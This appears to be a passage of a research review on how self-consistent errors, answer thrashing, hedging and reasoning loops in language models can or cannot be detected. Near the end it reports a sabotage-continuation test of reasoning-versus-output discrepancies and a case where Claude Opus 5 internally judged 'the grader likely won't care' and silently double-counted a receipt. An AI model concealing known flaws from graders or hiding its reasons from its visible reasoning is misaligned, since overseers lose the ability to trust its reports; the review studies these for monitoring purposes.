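In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Three of their four datasets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth requires calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering its options, and made three variants for each. The "judges" in the title are models used to evaluate other models' work, but in this experiment the models answered the questions themselves.

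Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means that the original question and all its variants received the same answer. This is partly because nearly 90% of all answers, right or wrong, were this consistent. By the paper's counts, 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but someone who rejected every answer scoring below 0.8 would still have accepted most of the mistakes.

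Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical in every variant, and take this as evidence of a stable preference for the wrong answer, but the figure seems to reflect the format of the questions. If one of the four answers differs, the score drops to 0.59, so a score of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question requires all four to agree. The number of identical errors, 942, equals the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice datasets.

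The 6% error rate is far below the 48% that Ding found for GPT-4.1, but the questions were different, and these models answered about 91% of them correctly. The same level of agreement can therefore carry a very different risk of error, depending on how often the model is right on that kind of question.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in training and often in size, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each of which uses the same parameters to answer with or without a reasoning trace. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode at a temperature of 0.6.

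Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This index is the chance that two of the $n$ wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are alike, the index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. It would be 1 if all four were alike and 0 if all four differed.

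The table gives the average index for each model on five sets of questions. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems without answer options, while GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has up to ten.

| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
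| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when models used reasoning, in all ten comparisons. A preference for certain answer letters can't explain the whole pattern, because the index also rose on problems without answer options.

Models may repeat wrong answers more with reasoning only because the two modes fail on different questions. The index requires at least two wrong answers per problem, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had 117 such problems without reasoning but only 25 with it. Those 25 might be problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few problems left, but in the other nine, wrong answers still matched each other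 more when the models reasoned. The evidence is the consistent direction of the differences, since four of the original ten were small enough to be due to chance when taken alone. All ten come from only two models.

### Why voting loses little

When a model's wrong answers agree more often, majority voting should become less effective, but only on questions where some but not most of the answers are right. If three of eight answers are right, the right answer wins when the five wrong ones all differ but loses when four of them agree. If five are right, the right answer wins however the wrong ones are distributed, and if none is right, it can't win.

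Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer questions where voting could go wrong. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. This roughly offset the harm from errors being more similar.

A simple comparison of accuracy would have given a different impression. Althoubi tested eight models or modes in all, four with reasoning and four without. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 points without it. But the reasoning models had fewer mistakes left to correct, and in both groups voting removed about a quarter of them. (Weighting the votes by confidence brought no significant improvement.)

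On questions where a minority of answers were right, the right answer won the vote 10% of the time with reasoning and 14% without. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning. Across the four datasets other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without for the 8B model, and 0.83 and 0.89 for the 32B model.

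### Do errors become more variable as reasoning lengthens?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Althoubi's: the longer a model reasons, the more its errors vary. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

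$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

Several versions of this calculation gave similar results. The Brier score version is the easiest to work through. Each answer becomes a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose A is the right answer and a model chooses A half the time and B half the time. Its average answer is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5. Each answer is also a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

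This measure can differ sharply from Althoubi's collision index, as three simple cases show:

| Answers to a question whose right answer is A | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A model's error-incoherence can rise while its mistakes remain identical. Between the first row and the second, it rises from 0 to 0.5 only because the model starts to get the question right half the time.

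Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question, splitting the responses to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the responses with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence.

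This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the variation, since a model may write more because it is undecided between two answers. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. That result fits Althoubi's better, since both come from changing how much a model is allowed to reason.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Althoubi compared the same model with and without reasoning and measured only how similar its wrong answers were. Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning, and their measure also depends on how often the answers are right. Reasoning may lead a model to settle on one answer in most cases, and unusually long traces may mark the cases where it doesn't. Neither study used the other's measure, so this explanation is untested.

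Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary for a wider audience, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Some of their evidence is more relevant to this concern than a science quiz is. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, nearly every response was different. But a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question isn't necessarily pursuing a goal, since it may have learned something false.

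### Misconceptions and shared training data

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be responsible. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives a similar explanation for errors that persist however the prompt is worded. A model that has learned a myth as fact has no uncertainty to measure, so detecting the error requires checking the answer against an outside source.

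Greater consistency can make such errors more harmful, because a model that applies its concepts consistently will also apply the mistaken ones consistently. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

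If misconceptions come from text that many developers use, different models should make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

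Shared training data could explain this, but the study did not examine training data. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error.

Ding's stricter comparison accounted for how often each model chose each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them (67%, compared with an expected 31%). The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the wrong answers matched on 6 of 12 questions, which could be due to chance. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess would arise because the same questions are hard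 for both models.

Tan and colleagues measured overlap differently, and their figure is much lower. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, but that total includes questions that Llama answered correctly. Suppose one model makes 100 consistent errors, and a second model is wrong on 15 of those questions and gives the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15. The overlap is 10% of the first model's errors, but 67% of the questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore catch many consistent errors, but its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

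### Does a second developer's model help?

One might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%.

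Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' judgments from their internal activations. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, that difference would reduce shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate would reduce them to 4.2% even at the higher correlation. The measured effect of using different families was smaller still. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Adding more models may not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

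They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they have both certainly made the same error. But if both accept only the false claim, as they typically would if they shared a misconception, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing.

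### Reinforcement learning and the loss of alternatives

Training can also make a model less likely to explore alternatives. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for right answers, whether it reaches them by one method or many. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training narrows the choice of method or only the choice of words. The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition mathematics problems and grouped steps with the same meaning to build a tree for each problem, with branches where solutions took different approaches.

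Saha and colleagues then compared models that had only learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning with models trained by reinforcement learning. In all four model families, the models trained by reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between approaches that differed in meaning. For two of the families, they also sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in the solutions. After reinforcement learning, the models produced fewer distinct approaches, and a larger share of the continuations followed the most common one.

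In an experiment with mazes, reinforcement learning taught Qwen3-8B to avoid illegal moves but also made it less likely to try different legal routes. The model solved 13.0% of the mazes after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.6% before it. But when a program prevented both versions from walking into walls, the one without reinforcement learning solved 62.6% and the other only 39.2%.

A narrower range of approaches could lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. Saha and colleagues did not test this, because they built their trees only from correct solutions. Their models also became better at recovering from a misleading step, which should prevent some errors. This training alone cannot explain Althoubi's result, since the parameters were the same with reasoning on and off. It could still contribute if its effect appears mainly when the model writes a reasoning trace.

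### Errors that later text builds on

A language model treats its own earlier words as part of the text to continue. If it begins a biography by giving someone the wrong profession, it may then invent an employer and a prize to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in long answers by Qwen3 models, after checking each claim against web sources. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters.

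Chakrabarti concludes that larger models "snowball mistakes faster" because an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by a larger factor in those models. That factor is larger mainly because they make fewer mistakes after supported claims. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these rates by each model's factor gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model did better in both situations. Neighboring claims may also concern the same obscure detail, in which case both could be wrong without one causing the other.

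The follow-on errors were harder to detect. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a series, possibly because the first error narrows what can plausibly come next. Once the text describes a painter as a chemist, for example, a prize in chemistry becomes a likely continuation.

This process can explain why a model seems certain of a false statement late in an answer. It can't by itself explain why separate answers agree, because each one starts over from the question. For them all to end in the same error, the model must also tend to make the same early mistake each time, or reach the same wrong conclusion even when its answers begin differently.

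## What does a change of answer during reasoning show?

In a reasoning trace, a model may write down an answer, check it and replace it, which is often how it gets a problem right. But it may also return to an answer it has just rejected, reject it again, and stop without settling on an answer. A measure of confusion based on changes of answer has to distinguish these two cases.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It first writes 398, then works out 340 + 68, changes its answer to 408 and keeps it. The calculation gave it a reason to change. If the model instead writes 408, 398, 408 and 398 with no new calculation in between, it has contradicted itself without resolving the contradiction.

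### Counting the changes

A model switches answers when it commits to an answer that differs from the last one it committed to. The trace that ends in 408 has one switch, and the one that ends in 398 has three. Commitments are hard to recognise, since a model may write "say the answer is 48" just to test that answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, estimates how many training transcripts contain at least ten reversions, where the model commits to an answer and then changes it. A threshold of ten excludes ordinary checking, but it also excludes transcripts in which the model switches four times and never settles on an answer.

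An easier way to find changes of answer is to search the reasoning for words such as "wait". Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, searched for nine words and phrases, including "wait", "mistake" and "let me re". In a check of 100 matches, 94 marked real reconsideration, and the rest were false matches such as "let me rewrite the equation". The check doesn't measure how many corrections the search missed, and a model may write a new number without comment. "But" is a less reliable marker than "wait" because it is common in ordinary argument ("x is even, but y is odd").

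Counts of hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" need an adjustment for length, because a longer trace will contain more of them. A 400-word trace with six hedges has 1.5 per hundred words. This rate ignores where the hedges are, so a trace that begins with six hedges and then proves its answer gets the same score as one of the same length that ends with six. It helps to count the hedges in the last part of the trace separately.

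A conflict between the trace and the final answer is rarer but easier to interpret. If the last calculation gives 24 and the model answers 48, something has gone wrong, even if the wording is confident.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains an example of such a conflict. During training, the model worked on a problem about the area of a triangle and reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it kept writing 48. It noted the error, wrote in capital letters that the answer was 24, and then wrote 48 again. At one point it suggested that "a demon has possessed me". The model switched between the two answers at least six times in the published excerpt. Its final response correctly derived 24 but gave the area as 48.

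Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and traces it to a mistake in the training data. The problem was wrongly labelled with the answer 48, so training rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model seems to have memorised it while still being able to calculate the right one.

Evidence from inside the network supports this explanation. Researchers can link some patterns in a model's activations, called features, to particular topics or outputs. Anthropic traced the 48 the model wrote back to a "say 48" feature, using an attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to an output. That feature was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. Its description included the phrase "the standard answer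 is 48". Either method could give misleading results, and the analysis covers a single transcript, but both results fit the known error in the label.

The model was confused here in the sense that it held two conflicting answers, one from memory and one from calculation. It calculated the right answer repeatedly, so it was not ignorant, and more knowledge of geometry would not have helped. A corrected label might have prevented the problem.

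Other signs could easily miss a conflict like this. If the model ended every attempt with 48, its final answers would agree perfectly, and a grader that used the same faulty label would mark them correct.

### Panic and frustration

Anthropic also found features related to emotions. One for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. A feature for admitting mistakes, such as typing errors, was also active in many of the transcripts, and one for frustration was active in some. Such features might help to detect a conflict, whether or not the model feels anything.

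The panic and frustration features seem to accompany difficulty in general, so they don't seem specific enough to identify switching between answers. The panic feature was also active in many long traces with no expressed distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes. The frustration feature was active when the model repeatedly failed to evaluate an integral, even though the model was not switching between two answers.

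For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the readings for emotion concepts over 40 examples of thrashing. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and fell when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. The timing suggests that the network detects the error almost at once. However, the model was also writing angry remarks, which the later readings may partly reflect.

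### How common thrashing is, and what else causes it

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and was around 70% less frequent during Mythos Preview's training than during Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%, far below the 0.5% of episodes in which its panic feature was active. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expected thrashing to be very rare in real use of either model.

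The Mythos Preview results also changed the explanation. The model thrashed over things that weren't answers, such as variable names in code, so wrong labels were not always responsible. In one example, described on the web page *Answer Thrashing*, the model tried to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". In another, it kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810. Anthropic now suggests that the broader cause is memorised sequences, which may be answers or other familiar strings of text.

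A model can also switch answers because it has good reasons for both. Claude Opus 5 switched 30 times on a probability problem that could be read in two ways, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5. The reading that gave 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while the one that gave 1/3 made the problem better defined. At one point the model put the chances at "50-50", or perhaps 55 to 45. It couldn't decide what the question meant, and a clarification would have settled that. The trace received the highest possible score for distress, even though the model was not trying to write one answer and producing another.

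Counting switches does not distinguish these causes. Anthropic reports that the share of traces with at least ten reversions never exceeded 4% during the post-training of Opus 5, but exceeded 10% early in the post-training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% for thrashing, partly because they include every kind of sustained indecision. Finding the cause requires reading the reasoning between switches. New arguments for each side suggest an ambiguous or difficult question, while an unchanged calculation followed by the wrong number suggests a memorised sequence.

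### Instability as a warning of failure

A model may be uncertain without writing down any alternative answer, and its token probabilities might reveal this. *EDIS* (2026) compared how token entropy changes during right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Entropy mostly stayed low in right solutions, but in wrong ones it often fell and then jumped back up, or climbed over several tokens. Average entropy separated the two much less well, because the averages largely overlapped.

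Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tried to predict failure from the instability of a single answer. At each token $t$ they computed

$$I_t = D_t + H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the token entropy. $D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token. It is 0 if they are the same and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they have no likely token in common. The score for the whole answer is the highest value of $I_t$ anywhere in it.

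The tests covered six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on the GSM8K word problems and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA. The signal is modest, but calculating the score requires only one answer and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

Nearly all of the signal comes from entropy. In a test of Llama-3.2-1B on 300 problems, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, the highest entropy alone had 0.650, and the highest divergence alone had 0.511, which is close to chance. Chen, Cheng and colleagues suspect that using only the most likely tokens weakened the divergence. A simpler reason may be that divergence is also high in ordinary fluent text. A model can put all its probability on "capital" as the next word and then all of it on "of" as the word after that. The divergence between those two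 steps is at its maximum, although the model hasn't changed its answer. Almost every answer, right or wrong, will contain such a pair of tokens.

The score is therefore closer to a measure of the highest uncertainty within an answer than of a change of answer. This fits the *EDIS* result, because two solutions with the same average entropy can differ in their highest entropy.

### Early and late doubt

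The timing of peak instability may also matter. In 100 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that 46% of those with a peak in the first quarter were right, compared with 14% of those with a peak in the second half. They call early instability "corrective" and late instability "destructive", arguing that a model needs time to recover.

Only 14 answers had a late peak, and two of those were right. A peak near the end also leaves the model little text to recover in, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the first 50 tokens. Accuracy again fell as the peak came later, from 54% to 47% to 28%. But they did not check whether the model had written something wrong and then revised it. An early peak may occur when the model is choosing how to begin a solution that it then completes without difficulty.

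Some wrong answers show little instability. For the 300 problems, the researchers defined a "stable wrong" answer as an error in the fifth of answers with the lowest instability scores. About 263 answers were wrong, and the reported difference in accuracy between the most and least stable fifths implies that 36 to 49 of these errors, or 14% to 19%, were stable. The definition limits the share to 23%, because only 60 answers could qualify. It also can't establish how many errors involved no hesitation in absolute terms.

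In a test on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed, and right answers nearly always had higher instability than wrong ones (AUROC 0.054). Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to errors that the model made without hesitation. However, only 2.7% of its 300 answers were graded as right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The way they extracted and graded short answers probably explains much of this low score, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

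### Do models notice their own errors?

Theron tested whether stated confidence falls at the moment a model makes an error. Four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right.

Theron kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts but not in others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each attempt. Claude's choice matched Theron's own in 28 of 30 attempts. Of the 2,017 attempts with an error, 231 still reached the right answer, through a different route or because errors cancelled out.

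At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at less than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell this much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. When Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561 for distinguishing sound reasoning from reasoning that already contained an error.

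Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, changed both percentages to 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another version, Theron left the percentages unchanged and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" to say that the step contained an error. Theron also changed the percentages in the same way in some solutions with no errors.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% inserted: final answer right | Wrong step, 10% inserted: final answer right | Wrong step, "Wait" inserted: final answer right | No error, 95% inserted: final answer right | No error, 10% inserted: final answer right |
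|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low number made every model more likely to recover from an error, even though it contained no information about what was wrong. It also led every model to abandon some correct reasoning. For Llama, the gain was 10.2 percentage points when there was an error, and the loss was 13.0 points when there was none. If a monitor inserted "10%" whenever it flagged a mistake, more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of its flags would have to be correct for the insertions to help Llama overall.

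The same experiment shows a weakness in counting words of reconsideration, such as "wait". In one condition, Theron told the models to re-examine their work if the second percentage was below 50%. When Theron inserted 10%, Llama used such words in 92.3% of its continuations from a wrong step and 91.7% of those from a correct one. Llama was responding to the number, so the words did not show that it had found a mistake. Even with this reconsideration, it reached the right answer in only 32.5% of the continuations from a wrong step.

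These results show that the percentages don't reflect errors, but they don't show whether the network detects them internally, because Theron did not compare the percentages with token probabilities or internal activations. The models might have found more of their errors if they had reviewed a solution in a separate prompt, or if their developers had trained them to backtrack, as is usual for reasoning models.

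### What a trace can leave out

Theron's insertions changed the models' final answers, and sentences that Saxena and Upadhyay inserted at the end of a trace changed whether models used a search tool. The text of a trace can therefore affect what a model does next, but the trace may still omit some of what affected the answer or describe the causes incorrectly.

A reasoning trace can be good evidence that a conflict exists but poor evidence of its cause. In the triangle problem, the trace accurately recorded that the model was calculating 24 and writing 48. But the model blamed an accident, a demon and possessed fingers, when the likely cause was that training had rewarded the wrong answer.

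The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how often models' reasoning disagreed with their output. It gave Claude models a partly completed task in which they appeared to have already sabotaged AI safety research, and let them continue. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists the institute's discrepancy rates as 1.6% for that model, 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5, and between 2.7% and 5.4% for three others. The reliability of a reasoning trace can thus vary widely even among one developer's models. The rates don't include cases where a model left the same reason out of both its reasoning and its output, because comparing the two texts can't reveal them.

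To look for such omissions, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at each token into a short description. In one case, while auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that it might count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions for the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice without mentioning the overlap.

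The company found a related pattern. When the model invented facts, its activations represented them as fabricated, at least according to the descriptions. The company also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In such cases, counting hedges would understate the model's uncertainty.

The autoencoder's descriptions are generated text and may contain errors. They came from an early version of Opus 5, mostly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common such omissions are. But if the description in the expenses case is right, counting switches or hedges in the visible reasoning would not have revealed why the note was missing.

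## Does circular reasoning mean the model is stuck?

A reasoning trace can also be circular while its answer stays the same. Whether this is a sign of confusion depends on what "circular" means. People use the word for assuming the conclusion of an argument, returning to the same idea in new words, and repeating text word for word.

A circular argument relies on the claim it is supposed to prove. A model might argue that Canberra is the capital of Australia because parliament meets there, and that parliament must meet there because Canberra is the capital. To detect this, someone would have to list the claims in a trace, note which claims each one relies on, and check whether any claim ends up supporting itself. A search for repeated text could miss it, because a circular argument can be short and lead straight to a confident answer.

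Researchers detect when a model returns to the same idea by representing each sentence as a list of numbers that reflects its content, then looking for sentences with similar numbers. Word-for-word repetition is easier to find, since a program only has to count matching text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds of repetition but, despite its title, does not study arguments that assume their conclusion.

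Repetition is an old problem in language models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that models writing ordinary prose fell into loops when a program searched for the most probable text or sampled at a low temperature. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that one earlier copy of a sentence made a model more likely to repeat it in over 90% of cases, and that the probability rose with each repetition.

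### When returning to an idea is normal

A reasoning model that returns to an earlier step isn't necessarily stuck, just as a mathematician isn't when going back to an equation after a failed attempt. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps in models' solutions into 200 groups by similarity of activations and counted how often a model came back to the group it revisited most. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters returned about five times per problem, much more often than its base model. Returns were more common on harder problems, and Minegishi and colleagues associate them with better accuracy.

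Their groups are broad, though. One contains multiplications and another contains sentences with "Wait", so returning to a group may only mean that the model multiplied two more numbers. Longer traces also give a model more chances to return. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) found that wide exploration was associated with correct answers, but that the final path to a correct answer usually had few cycles. Going back therefore seems more useful during the search than in the final solution.

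A narrower definition of circular reasoning comes closer to describing a stuck model. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a loop only if the model restarts from a step it has already found to be wrong. On AIME 2025 problems with greedy decoding, 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed attempts contained such a loop, compared with 52% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model loops this way and still succeeds.

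### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues built a test set, LoopBench, from tasks they had seen cause loops. They had GPT-5 write 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division, and Newton's method, which finds a root by improving an estimate step by step. The other four are puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid or working out who is lying. The model being tested is told not to skip any steps.

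In a numerical loop, the model repeats the same digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats the same sentence or group of sentences. The table shows how often six of the models looped. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
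| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Ordinary problems caused far fewer loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 6.7% of AIME 2025.

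Some of the loops may come from flawed problems. One published example asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop if the model writes one digit per token.

Two other examples have no solution. In a grid puzzle, the coordinates of the start add up to 0 and those of the goal to 36. Each move changes the sum by 1, but the rules forbid every point in between whose sum is divisible by 3, so no path can get past a sum of 3. In a puzzle about hidden numbers, each of 16 logicians sees the other numbers in their row and knows that the row adds up to 50. They could all work out their own number immediately, yet the puzzle states that nobody can for 35 rounds. A model that goes in circles on such a puzzle may be reasoning quite well about an impossible task.

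### From impasse to loop

Duan and colleagues examined the loops most closely in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Statement loops usually began with an impasse, in which the model could not find a solution but kept trying. It wrote sentences such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try", and more and more of its sentences began with "But" or "Wait".

At this stage the wording still varied, but when Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences by their activations, they found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups. One group contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem," so the model was repeating ideas before it began repeating words.

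Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's continuation to attention, the mechanism by which a network gives different weights to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The models gave most weight to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern the paper calls "V-shaped". This works well in ordinary text, but once the recent text consists of copies, the model bases its next token mostly on them, which makes another copy more likely. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the attention weights to see whether the loop would stop.

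A model can fall into a numerical loop without being stuck on the problem. A long decimal expansion can fill the recent text with similar digits, and the model then continues the pattern.

### Why a stuck model looks certain

When a loop begins, token entropy falls towards zero and the probability of the most likely token rises towards 1. Duan and colleagues saw this in both kinds of loop, and *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes loops as a low-entropy state that reinforces itself. The model can predict the next token with near certainty because it has just written the same passage, even if it cannot solve the problem.

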